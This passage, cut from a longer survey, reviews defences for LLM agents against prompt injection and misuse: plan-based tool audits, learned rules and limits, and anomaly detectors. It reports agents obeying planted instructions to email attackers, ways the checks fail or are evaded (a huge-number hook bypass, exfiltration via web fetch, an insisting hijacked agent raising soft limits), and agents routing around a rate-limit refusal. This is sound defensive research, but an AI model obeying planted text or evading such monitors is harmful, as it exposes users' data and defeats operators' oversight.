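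In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of a networking event and the names and email addresses of the other attendees. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent obeyed it. The audit would have blocked that email because sending mail was not in the plan, and it would have allowed both lookups.

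### What the audit caught and what it wrongly flagged

Shavit applied the audit to old AgentDojo records of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and reported results for 76 tasks held out from development. An attack counts as successful if it worked on the undefended agent and the audit would not have flagged the first malicious call. The table also shows results based on the first call that could do harm, which excludes simple lookups of the user's own data.

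| Rules in force | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, first harmful call | Benign tasks flagged | Benign tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and arguments | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist, arguments and order | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Allowlist and arguments, local reads exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
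| All rules, local reads exempt | 11.4% | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The allowlist provided most of the protection. It also caused a substantial share of the false alarms, because the plans listed on average only about four of the 11 to 28 available tools. At least 15% of the attack-free runs used a tool that the plan had left out.

Adding argument rules cut attack success by 4.7 points and raised the share of benign tasks flagged by 16.7 points. Adding order rules cut attack success by another 2.2 points and raised the flagged share by another 7.5 points. Both kinds of rule therefore flagged about 3.5 points more benign tasks for each point they cut from attack success. But a call with the wrong arguments only goes to review, while the audit blocks a call that comes too early. Order rules therefore nearly doubled the share of benign tasks with a blocked call, from 16.2% to 31.1%. Shavit considers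 them the least worthwhile of the three kinds of rule, which seems right for an operator who cares about interrupted work.

Argument rules helped less than they might have because the user's request often lacks the details needed for these rules. About 61% of steps left their arguments unrestricted. Across all attacked runs, the full audit allowed 10.6% of malicious calls.

### Exempting lookups and reviewing flags

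Many of the false alarms came from harmless lookups, such as reading the messages in a chat channel. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages, then exempted the first 44 from the audit's checks. With the allowlist and argument rules in force, the share of benign tasks blocked fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, and attack success at the first harmful call did not change.

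The exemption rests on the assumption that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. That assumption is false for fetching a web page, because the address can carry stolen data to an attacker's server. When Shavit also exempted the web-fetching tool, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8% under the full set of rules.

A second model can also review the calls that the audit flags. Shavit used GPT-5.2, which saw the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but not what the tools had returned. It could run short calculations, for example to check whether a recipient's name appeared in the request. With the allowlist, argument rules and exemption in place, the reviewer cleared seven of 28 flagged benign calls and none of 226 harmful ones. The share of benign tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1% in this test, which used only one set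 of plans. Each review took a few seconds.

This is a modest gain with no measured loss of security. The reviewer can't do much better without seeing the tool results, because it can't check where an argument came from. But showing it those results would expose it to the planted instructions. Even if the reviewer doesn't see the results, an attacker who can influence a call's arguments might write text aimed at the reviewer. Shavit did not test such attacks.

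### A simpler filter, and the limits of old records

AgentDojo already includes a much simpler defence, in which a model chooses the relevant tools from the task description before the agent starts. On the same 76 tasks, this tool filter cut attack success to 6.5%. The agent completed 69.7% of attack-free tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defence. Shavit's allowlist had an attack success rate of 9.6% at the first harmful call, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Argument rules reduced this to 4.3% and the full audit to 2.0%, so the extra rules may lower attack success by a few percentage points.

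It is unclear whether those points are worth the lost work, because Shavit measured the two defences in different ways. AgentDojo ran the agent live with the filter in place, so it could look for another way to finish its task. Shavit replayed old records, in which the agent can't respond to a refusal. A replay counts a benign task as lost after one blocked call and an attack as stopped after one flagged call, although a live agent might have found another way to finish the task or reach the attacker's goal. The replay therefore makes the audit look both safer and more disruptive than it would probably be in use.

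Shavit tried to settle the question with a live pilot using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 attacked runs, but the agent never followed its instructions. Shavit did not run the defended versions because there were no successful attacks to prevent. The 45.7% starting point thus applies to an older agent that was more susceptible to planted instructions.

The pilot doesn't show that newer agents can do without rules. No attack succeeded in its 20 runs, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the pilot used the same standard attack as the old records. Tests that assume the agent is already hijacked avoid this problem because they measure what the policy permits, not how easily the model is hijacked. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed, the tool allowlist still stopped 73% of attacks.

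A separate experiment by Shavit confirmed that a plan derived from the user's request can't recognise an intruder who has taken over the account.

### One policy at four enforcement points

A rule has no effect unless the call reaches it in a usable form. An operator can check calls inside the agent's own code, at a gateway in front of an MCP server, at a proxy on the network, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw sent the same test cases through all four, with a single service making the decisions. The verdicts at the gateway, proxy and hook matched those inside the agent's code in all 1,865 comparisons per run.

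The hook failed on five other cases. When a call contained a whole number of $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook stopped before it consulted the decision service. Without a verdict, Shaw's system lets the call continue and raises an alert by default (fail-open), but it can be set to refuse the call instead (fail-closed). Under the default setting, an agent could therefore escape a rule by adding one huge number to a call, unless the coding agent's own permission checks stopped the call.

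Agreement between the enforcement points also covers only the calls that each of them could carry. The hook could not carry 1,188 of the 1,540 test cases (77%), mainly because of how the test software was set up. Missing information can also disable a rule silently. If a call arrives without a network destination, Shaw's system marks a rule about destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. Even a strict allowlist of destinations therefore gives no protection at a gateway that doesn't report destinations. Shaw built this system and tested no others, so other products may behave differently, but an operator can run the same kind of test on any of them.

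### The three cases under per-tool rules

In case A, where the assistant reads 400 files in one minute, a rule about which folders it may read works better than a rate limit. If the employee asked for a summary of one client's contract, the rule can limit the assistant to that client's folder. If the employee asked for an index of the archive, a task-specific rule can permit the whole archive and avoid the 13-minute wait that the rate limit imposed. Shavit's exemption for local reads would allow all 400 reads in either case, so protection would depend on catching a later attempt to send the files. Folder rules also don't stop a loop that keeps reading permitted files, so the company still needs a cap on reads.

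In case B, the assistant emails a confidential file to an outside address. The send-mail policy denies this if the address is not on the approved list. If the company's lawyer is on the list, the policy asks the employee, who can approve sending the draft contract. The policy blocks email to a new lawyer until somebody adds the address. A plan for the task avoids some of these problems. If the employee only wanted a summary of the inbox, sending mail isn't in the plan and the audit blocks the email. If the employee named the lawyer's address, the plan can require exactly that address. A request like "send this to our lawyer" is harder because the plan leaves the address open, so an attacker's address could pass. A rule like Sapien's could require an address from the company's contact list, which works as long as the attacker can't edit the list.

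In case C, the assistant pays $1,020 on a $1,000 invoice every day for a month. A rule that the payment must equal the invoice amount blocks the first of these payments. The rule needs access to an invoice that the attacker hasn't altered, but it doesn't need a payment history. A genuine late fee would also fail the check and need someone's approval. If the company allows payments up to 2% above the invoice to avoid approving late fees, all thirty inflated payments go through.

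## Rules and limits learned from records of normal sessions

A person or a model devised the rules in the previous section in advance. A company that has run its assistant for a few weeks can also derive rules from the traces of sessions in which nothing went wrong. A program can record which tools followed which and what arguments they received, then write rules based on those patterns. An operator can read the rules before they take effect and can later see why the system refused a call.

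Security researchers were deriving rules from logs before AI agents existed. *VEPA* (2026), which describes a system that revises an agent's policy while the agent works, cites Xu and Stoller, who derived compact authorization rules from logs in 2014. In 2018 Cotrini and colleagues worked with sparse logs, where the main concern is a rule that permits too much. The same concern applies to agents, because future legitimate sessions will differ from all the recorded ones. A rule that fits the records tightly will block some of those sessions, while a looser one may also let misuse through.

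### From recorded sessions to a policy

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives a policy from records of normal sessions. First, during a staging period, people use the agent for ordinary work while the system logs the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and the agent's written reasoning. The method assumes that no misuse happens during this period. An operator can discard rare inputs by setting a minimum number of occurrences or by reviewing them by hand.

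The system then builds a graph of permitted tool sequences. It adds an arrow from one tool to another if the second came directly after the first in at least one staging session, and it treats any path outside the graph as a violation. In one example, a research agent must list the files in a folder before reading one, and must read one before searching the web. It can repeat the reading and the searching any number of times.

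To restrict the inputs as well, the system converts each recorded tool call into a list of 150 numbers. Of these, 64 represent the tool's input, 32 the agent's reasoning, 32 the result and 16 the type of tool. The other six are measurements such as the time of day, the processing time and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes). Calls with similar numbers form a cluster. For an AI travel agent, calls with the inputs "New York" and "Chicago" might fall into one cluster of American cities.

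Each cluster gets one rule. For a measurement, the rule is the range of values in the cluster. For text, the program looks for shared beginnings and endings and writes a pattern, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then merges the patterns into a shorter list. If an agent has only ever written to colleagues, the pattern might accept any address at the company's domain, so nobody has to list every employee. A call to a tool $T$ with $K$ clusters must satisfy the graph and at least one of the cluster rules $R_1$ to $R_K$:

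$$\text{permit} = (\text{the graph allows this path to } T) \wedge (R_1 \vee R_2 \vee \dots \vee R_K)$$

When a call fails this test, the system raises an alert and tells the agent's model about the violation. In serious cases it can end the session. Each agent has its own policy for each tool, because a research agent may read office documents with the same tool that an IT support agent uses to read system settings.

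### Eighteen of twenty misuse cases

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary and one that diagnoses computer problems. For each application, they wrote 100 ordinary inputs and used 60 for the staging period. The test used the other 40 plus ten misuse inputs.

| | Research assistant | IT support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse inputs caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
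| Ordinary inputs wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Ordinary inputs on which the agent's model made an error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

Twenty cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. With 18 of the 20 detected, the 95% confidence interval is 68% to 99%, so true recall could be close to two-thirds. For the 10% false positive rate, the interval is about 4% to 19%.

The six model errors also affect users. In each case, the agent's model, GPT-4.1, invented a file name or chose an irrelevant tool, and AgentGuardian flagged it. Abaev and colleagues exclude these errors from the false positive rate because the agent made the mistake, which is fair when judging the detector. But the users' requests were legitimate, and the system flagged 14 of 80 such requests, or 17.5%, when these errors are included. With a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, such errors rose from four to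 24 in the research application and from two to 13 in IT support.

Some of the misuse cases were very easy to detect. Two of the published examples for the research assistant contain invalid email addresses, one with two @ signs and one with none. An ordinary web form would reject both, but a real attacker would supply a working address. The IT examples are more realistic. In one, a command to list every user on the company's network follows a complaint about a slow computer.

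Half of the false rejections came from unusually long inputs or slow processing, even though the test allowed most measurements to reach twice their learned limit. The others came from legitimate sequences of tools that had not occurred during staging. If a fraction $p$ of legitimate sessions contains a particular step, the chance that $n$ recorded sessions all lack it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A step that occurs in one session in 20 has about a 5% chance of being missed in 60 sessions, and a step that occurs in one session in 100 has a 55% chance. An agent with many rare but legitimate steps will therefore start work with a graph that lacks several of them.

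Adding more records can loosen some rules and tighten others. A numeric range can only widen and the graph can only gain arrows, but the text patterns became stricter. With ten sessions, the pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text, and with 60 it was much narrower, presumably because the program had enough examples to find a common structure. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that even a good pattern can't reliably separate harmless free text from a malicious instruction.

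### A rule that accepts every text file

AgentGuardian's example policy for the research agent includes this pattern for the files it may read:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and `[^\s]*` stands for any run of characters without a space. The first alternative accepts text files in the Cars folder. The second accepts files in the AI folder whose names begin with "ai-" and end with "-2025". The third accepts any path that starts with "./", ends in ".txt" and has no spaces. A file called ./HR/salaries.txt would pass, and so would a path that uses ".." to leave the working folder.

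The accompanying description says the rule limits the agent to the Cars and AI folders, but the printed pattern does not do this. The pattern may contain a copying error, or the staging sessions may have included a file elsewhere that the merging step turned into a general exception. Either way, the pattern's first two alternatives are redundant, and the rule looks far stricter than it is.

This gap in the rule is a good argument for readable rules, because anyone who knows the notation can find it in a minute. But someone has to check the patterns, and a company with dozens of agents could have hundreds. An easy safeguard is to test each learned rule against a few files that the agent must never open.

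### Learning the order of calls and the reasons for them

AgentGuardian's rules check a call's input and the tools that came before it, but they don't compare the input with what an earlier tool returned. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adds that comparison. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments by looking up keywords for their symptoms, asking a tool for suitable departments and fetching a checklist from each one.

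TraceAegis sorts tools into levels by the order in which past sessions used them. Tools on the same level can be used in any order, so fetching the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one counts as the same behaviour as the reverse. The system cuts each session into short chains of tool calls, each covering one department, and flags any chain missing from its records. A language model also summarises the circumstances in which each chain occurred, for example that knee pain and arm pain lead to orthopaedics. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of calls is normal, but the circumstances don't match the summary.

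Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for this agent, and as many of each for an agent that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal traces contained a new sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half contained a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as directing a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Many traces in this second group are better described as mistakes than as misuse.

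With the language model DeepSeek-V3 checking the circumstances, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal traces for the hospital agent and 93% for the purchasing agent. The same model caught 78% and 76% when it judged the traces without the learned rules. TraceAegis's precision was 97% and 93%, which implies false positive rates of about 3% and 7% if each test included 300 normal traces, as the published accuracy suggests. But half of the test traces were abnormal. If only 2% of sessions contained misuse, the hospital detector's precision would fall to about 37%.

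The rules about order were more dependable than the rules about circumstances. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences with each of five language models. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content, depending on the model. Under the model's instructions, two sets of circumstances match if they share one similar item, and extra items don't count against a match. A hijacked session that combines a normal reason with an abnormal one might therefore pass.

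In another test at a technology company, a red team attacked an agent that follows five fixed stages to search code for security flaws. In one attack, instructions hidden in a settings file made the agent write its report before running the final check. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, but Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test.

All three agents follow a nearly fixed procedure, so the normal order is easy to learn. An office assistant that summarises mail in the morning and pays invoices in the afternoon has no single procedure to learn.

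### Automata that predict failure

Less constrained agents can still be surprisingly regular. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from twelve public collections of traces, including web browsing, customer service and software repair. An automaton is a map of states and the permitted moves between them. Each of theirs has a starting state and one state for each activity, such as searching or editing. It permits the moves made in past sessions, except most of those that occurred only once.

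The resulting maps had only 7 to 43 states, and almost all new traces followed them. In the eight collections where Cho and colleagues tested traces with shuffled steps, the maps rejected at least 99.9% of them. In a set of customer service tasks, one map built from the traces of four language models fitted each model perfectly. Rules about the order of calls may therefore still work after a company changes its model, at least if the tools and tasks stay the same.

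Cho and colleagues also calculate how many sessions the map needs. If the agent has $r$ legitimate moves and each occurs in at least a fraction $p$ of sessions, then

$$N \geq \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

sessions are enough to observe every move, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For a software agent with 51 moves, the rarest of which occurs in 1% of sessions, 95% certainty requires 693 sessions. AgentGuardian's test used 60 for each application.

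However, whether a trace fitted the automaton predicted the outcome of the task no better than guessing. To predict failure, Cho and colleagues trained a separate classifier on sessions labelled as successes or failures, using details such as how improbable each move was. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.94.

Task failure is different from misuse. An agent that can't repair a program has failed without exceeding its permissions, and a hijacked agent may finish the user's task while also sending a file to an attacker. ATBench is the only collection that labels its sessions as safe or unsafe, and the classifier reached 0.894 on it. This is encouraging, but the classifier needs labelled examples of unsafe sessions, and a company that has recorded only normal work has none.

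### Limits from similar tasks in the past

Learned sequences do not limit how much an agent does. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted instruction that makes an agent restart a computer service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but doing so this often keeps the service unavailable. RATION learns how much activity is normal for each type of task and intervenes when a session exceeds that amount.

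The approach is a form of risk-based access control, in which a system adds up the risk of successive actions and compares the total with a threshold. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed taking risk into account in access decisions, but few organisations adopted the idea. One difficulty is measuring the risk. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) uses a language model to estimate both the risk and the model's uncertainty. RATION uses counts instead, which are less open to dispute but miss any harm that doesn't raise a count.

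Before the agent starts work, a language model sorts past requests into task types, such as scheduling or correspondence. For each type, RATION permits every tool that the recorded sessions used. It also limits the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens. Each limit is the 95th percentile of the recorded sessions, meaning the smallest recorded value that at least 95% of them did not exceed. With fewer than 20 sessions, this is the largest recorded value.

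When a new request arrives, a model assigns it to a task type and extracts any restrictions the user stated. These can be a permitted value (such as a recipient), a maximum for one action (such as $200 per transfer) or a maximum total (such as three emails). A request that fits no type gets access to every tool and the highest limits of any type. An intruder who takes over the account and asks for something unusual may therefore get the loosest policy.

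Ordinary code then checks each call. It blocks any call that breaks a restriction in the request or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a learned limit, the code holds it, raises the limit by half, and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider. The agent can propose the call again if it still considers it necessary.

The learned limits are therefore much softer than a fixed rate limit. About one legitimate session in 20 should exceed a given limit at the 95th percentile, but most of these sessions are delayed only briefly. However, the learned limits place no firm upper bound on harm, because a hijacked agent that keeps insisting can raise them as far as it needs.

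### What each control contributed

Du and colleagues tested RATION's controls on two benchmarks, adding them one at a time. One is the telecom part of DTap, a large collection of simulated workplaces in which an automated attacker wrote the planted instructions. The other is AgentDyn, whose shopping, coding and household tasks depend on what the agent discovers as it works. In the table, "utility under attack" is the share of attacked sessions in which the agent still completes the user's task.

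| Controls in force | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: utility under attack | Telecom: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack | AgentDyn: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 75.5% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| Restrictions on single calls, from the request | 17.2% | 79.3% | 71.8% | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| Plus limits on totals, from the request | 14.7% | 78.5% | 71.8% | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
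| Plus the learned list of tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 70.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Plus the learned limits | 6.4% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% |

Restrictions based on the user's request provided most of the protection. On AgentDyn, attack success fell by 52.3 points. The request-based restrictions accounted for 44.6 of those points, the learned list of tools for 3.2 and the learned limits for 4.5. In the telecom tests, the request-based restrictions accounted for 27.6 points, the list of tools for 8.3 and the learned limits for none.

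The order of the rows affects these shares, because a control added late can stop only the attacks that earlier ones missed. Du and colleagues did not test the learned limits alone, so those limits may overlap with the other controls more than the table suggests. Even so, limiting totals to the number stated in the user's request cut attack success on AgentDyn by 13.3 points, three times as much as the learned limits did. Limits taken from the request also need no records of past sessions.

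The learned limits seem to have reduced the number of tasks agents completed on AgentDyn. When Du and colleagues added them, benign utility fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. AgentDyn has only about 60 attack-free tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and the 63.3% figure has a margin of error of ±12.1 points. Utility under attack fell by a similar amount, from 63.6% to 57.3%, but this result is harder to attribute to chance because it rests on several hundred sessions and has a margin of ±4.1 points. In the telecom tests, both measures rose slightly, well within the margin of error.

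The AgentDyn results also depend on an older model, GPT-4.1. Du and colleagues chose it because no attack on that benchmark succeeded against the newer GPT-5.4, even without a defence. However, attacks on DTap succeed against newer models. Across five models in the telecom tests, RATION cut the attack success rate from 24–82% to 2–10%.

Telecom was one of RATION's better areas. Across all 14 areas of DTap, RATION reduced attack success with GPT-5.4 from 38.7% to 16.5%, while benign utility barely changed, from 80.7% to 80.4%. Attacks still succeeded 35% of the time in coding tasks and 39% in medical tasks. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives a monitor little to check, which may explain part of the high rate in coding. Attackers who could study RATION and retry raised their success rate in the telecom tests, mainly by altering the tool descriptions that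 the system trusts.

The learned list of tools lets the agent complete more tasks than a list derived from the request alone. On attack-free AgentDyn tasks, the agent completed 63% with RATION, 7% with Progent's task-specific policies, and none with AgentDojo's tool filter. If a user asks the agent to deal with the instructions in an email, the tools it will need can't be determined from the request, but they can be from records of similar requests.

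### What this means for fixed limits

In their work on RATION, Du and colleagues compared policies for each task type with a single policy for each area of work, such as shopping. In the telecom tests, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time with the narrower policies and 7.5% with the broader ones. On AgentDyn, the rates were 1.4% and 2.1%. The policies differed in both their learned numeric limits and their lists of tools, so even these small gains may not come from the limits.

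The choice of percentile also made almost no difference. With limits at the 80th percentile, the 95th and the maximum, attack success was 6.8%, 6.4% and 6.4% in the telecom tests, and 1.1%, 1.4% and 1.0% on AgentDyn. Benign utility was highest at the 80th percentile on both benchmarks, although the strictest limit should, if anything, interrupt more legitimate work. These differences are small and probably noise.

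The comparison may be even less informative on AgentDyn. The benchmark seems to have about 20 tasks in each area, and Du and colleagues learned each policy from four-fifths of them, or about 16 tasks spread across several types. If each task ran once, every type had fewer than 20 recorded sessions, so the 95th percentile and the maximum were the same number. The gap between 1.4% and 1.0% would then reflect only variation between runs.

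No test used a single preset cap, such as 30 calls per session for every task, so the results don't show whether the records are worth collecting. An experienced operator might choose a limit close to the learned limit for a whole area of work, which is set at the highest number on record, and the results give little reason to expect the hand-chosen limit to do much worse. A preset cap could also use RATION's other features, which don't require records. It could count calls per session instead of per minute, so that an agent couldn't escape it by slowing down, and it could prompt the agent to reconsider a call before refusing it.

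Learned limits should be more useful where legitimate tasks differ greatly in how many calls they need. If scheduling a meeting takes five calls and indexing an archive takes 500, no single cap suits both. The benchmarks may include too few tasks that differ this much to show the benefit.

### Harmless errors on the web

Du and colleagues also tested RATION in two situations without an attacker. In the first, the user asks for information from a specific web page that no longer exists. In the second, the site refuses the agent's requests because there have been too many, as a fixed rate limit would. Some agents react by guessing other addresses on the site or searching local files.

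Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 sessions with a missing page and in 2 of 18 with a rate limit. The best of the other defences reduced these counts to 3 and 1, and RATION reduced both to 0. With RATION, the agent also completed all the tasks in matching sessions that had neither error, so the controls didn't interfere with normal work.

The samples are small, and zero unsafe sessions out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. A language model decided which sessions were unsafe, and Du and colleagues don't separate the effect of the learned limits from that of the other controls. Their explanation is still plausible, because one more attempt to find a missing page looks reasonable by itself and the problem appears only in the total number of attempts.

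The two sessions with a rate limit show that a refusal can itself push an agent to look for a way around a fixed limit. An operator who sets one should therefore also check what the agent does after reaching it.

### The three cases under learned rules

In case A, the assistant reads 400 files in one minute. AgentGuardian's graph would not stop this if it allows one read to follow another, as the research agent's graph does. The learned limit on processing time might stop it. In the example policy for the research agent, that limit is just under ten seconds, or about 20 seconds with the tolerance used in the test. The assistant would have read about 130 files within 20 seconds.

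RATION would intervene earlier. Suppose the employee asked for a summary of the inbox, and 95% of past summaries needed 25 calls or fewer. RATION holds the 26th call and prompts the assistant to reconsider. An assistant stuck in a loop may stop at that point. If it persists, the limit rises to 37, then 56, and so on, and the assistant goes through seven interventions before completing all 400 reads. A hijacked assistant could do this within minutes unless somebody is watching. If the employee asked for an index of the archive, the same interventions slow the work much less than the fixed limit did. The limit learned from past sessions of that type might even be high enough to avoid them.

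In case B, the assistant emails a confidential file to an outside address. One email won't exceed any learned limit. The learned list of tools blocks the email if the employee asked for an inbox summary and no past summary involved sending mail. If the employee asked for help with correspondence, the list includes the mail tool, so whether the email is blocked depends on the address. RATION can enforce an address that the employee typed, but it adds no restriction on an address that the assistant has to look up.

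AgentGuardian might have learned a pattern for addresses. If the staging sessions contained only mail to colleagues, the pattern probably blocks both the attacker's address and the outside lawyer's. If they contained mail to a dozen different firms, the pattern may have become broad enough to accept any valid address. Knowing where the assistant found the address would help. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's actions, describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks the source of each argument and combines this with learned behaviour and the user's intent. Such a system could treat an address from the company's contact list differently from one that appeared in an incoming email.

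In case C, the assistant pays $1,020 on a $1,000 invoice every day for a month. RATION would block this if the employee's request stated the correct amount each time. If the request is only to pay today's invoice, each session contains one normal-looking payment and stays within every learned limit. The totals reset each session, so they never include the monthly loss. AgentGuardian's numeric ranges cover measurements such as time and length, but the amount is part of the tool's text input, where a pattern that accepts $1,000 will probably accept $1,020 too.

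A learned range for payment amounts would not help either, because $1,020 is an ordinary sum for the company to pay. The system would have to learn a range for the ratio between the payment and the invoice. If that ratio had been exactly one in every past session, the learned range would catch the first inflated payment, just as the handwritten rule would. But RATION does not learn relationships between values in different tools, a limitation Du and colleagues acknowledge. And if the inflated payments began before the recording did, the learned ratio would be 1.02, so the rule would accept them.

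## Statistical and neural detectors of unusual behaviour

Statistical and neural detectors assign an anomaly score to a tool call or a whole session, often using hundreds of weak clues that nobody would think to write into a rule. They are harder to check than learned rules, which an operator can read before using, and their output seldom shows why a score is high. The meaning of a score depends mainly on the sessions the detector learned from.

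### Learning from normal sessions or from known attacks

Some detectors learn only from normal sessions. They can flag new kinds of attack, but they can also flag any harmless departure from the baseline. Other detectors learn from sessions labelled as normal or attacked, and look for differences between the two groups. They can learn to ignore harmless oddities, but may miss attacks unlike those in their training data.

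Researchers often call both "anomaly detection". *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) lists the term as a keyword, although its detector learned from about 4,000 labelled attacks.

### Distance from a user's habits

The oldest approach describes behaviour with a few summary statistics and measures how far they are from their usual values. Shavit built such a detector alongside the intent-graph audit. The detector describes the last 20 events of a session with a vector $\varphi$, which contains the share of calls that went to each tool, the variety of arguments each tool received, and four statistics on the time between calls.

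Entropy measures the variety of arguments. If a fraction $p_i$ of a tool's calls used the argument $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy of the recipient addresses is 0 bits for ten emails to one address and 3.3 bits for ten emails to ten different addresses.

The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance between the vector and its average in the baseline, $\mu$:

$$D_M(\varphi) = \sqrt{(\varphi-\mu)^{\mathsf{T}}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\varphi-\mu)}$$

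The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number normally varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The term $\lambda I$, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable when the baseline contains few sessions.

Suppose that file searches average 30% of an employee's calls and file reads average 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The two shares have a correlation of 0.8, because the employee usually searches for files before opening them. In one session, searches make up 40% of calls and reads 50%. Both shares are one standard deviation above average, and the distance (without $\lambda$) is 1.05. In another session, searches make up 20% and reads 50%. Each share is still one standard deviation from its average, so separate limits on searches and reads would treat the two sessions alike. But the distance is 3.16, because it is unusual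 for this employee to open many files with so few searches.

### Surprise at the next call

A sequence model uses the order of calls, which summary statistics ignore, to learn how likely each possible call is to come next. The "surprise" of a call is the negative logarithm of its probability. After the office assistant opens an invoice, for example, a model might give a payment a probability of 0.90, a file search 0.09 and an email 0.01. With natural logarithms, the surprise would be 0.11 for the payment, 2.4 for the search and 4.6 for the email.

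To score a longer record, a detector can average the surprise of its parts. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses this formula for a language model that reads an employee's day as text:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\ln P_1 + \ln P_2 + \dots + \ln P_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens that count towards the score, and $P_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th such token, given all the preceding text. The model learned from simulated activity logs of harmless employees. High scores "do not, by definition, mean malicious intent", according to the paper.

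Averaging can also hide a single bad call. If a session contains 19 calls, each with a probability of 0.90, and one email with a probability of 0.01, the average surprise is 0.33. A harmless but varied session of 20 calls, each with a probability of 0.70, scores higher, at 0.36. A detector that uses the highest surprise in the session would catch the email, but it would also flag every rare legitimate call.

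*WADE* (Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda, 2026) avoids averaging by checking each step as it happens. It monitors programs in WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in a web browser. Each program has its own LSTM (long short-term memory network), trained only on normal runs, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. If an attack makes a program skip from checking a password to processing data, without validating the data in between, the step is improbable and the system raises an alarm. On 67 vulnerable programs, WADE missed no attacks and had a false positive rate of 0.42%.

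That result probably doesn't carry over to agents, because an agent chooses each step as it goes, while a compiled program can only follow the paths in its code. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar LSTM on the requests that an agent's programs made to the operating system during normal sessions. Its average AUROC on attacks was 0.517, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to the sessions being short and using many different tools.

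### Reading arguments and results

A third approach uses the text of arguments and results. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each call with 384 numbers for its arguments and 384 for its result.

Zavrak then connects the calls in a graph. Consecutive calls get a link, and so do calls where text from one result reappears in the arguments of a later call, such as an account number that the agent reads in a file and then puts in an email. A graph neural network updates the numbers for each call using those of its neighbours. It then summarises the session by taking both the average and the maximum of each number:

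$$\mathbf{z}_G = \text{MEAN}(\{\mathbf{h}_i\}) \parallel \text{MAX}(\{\mathbf{h}_i\})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of numbers for call $i$, and the bars join two lists end to end. If two calls have the lists (0.2, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.1), the session's list is (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9). The maximum keeps a high value from a single odd call, which the average would dilute.

Zavrak's classifier learned from labelled attacks, but a detector can also use embeddings with normal sessions alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, group normal sessions into $K$ typical patterns. The anomaly score is the squared distance from a new session's embedding, $z(\mathcal{G})$, to the nearest pattern's centre, $c_k$:

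$$S(\mathcal{G}) = \min_k \|z(\mathcal{G})-c_k\|_2^2$$

Using several centres makes sense for an assistant that does very different jobs, because the average of paying an invoice and indexing an archive resembles neither. The operator can also set the threshold without examples of attacks. For a false positive rate of 1%, the operator chooses the score that 99% of the normal training sessions stay below. The actual false positive rate will be higher if future work differs from the recorded work.

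Zhang and colleagues report that Skynet achieved high recall with fewer than 1% false positives on three collections of unsafe or failed sessions. However, Abbasi and colleagues note that the normal and abnormal sessions came from different sources. Some of Skynet's success may therefore come from recognising the source of a session.

### What tool names alone reveal

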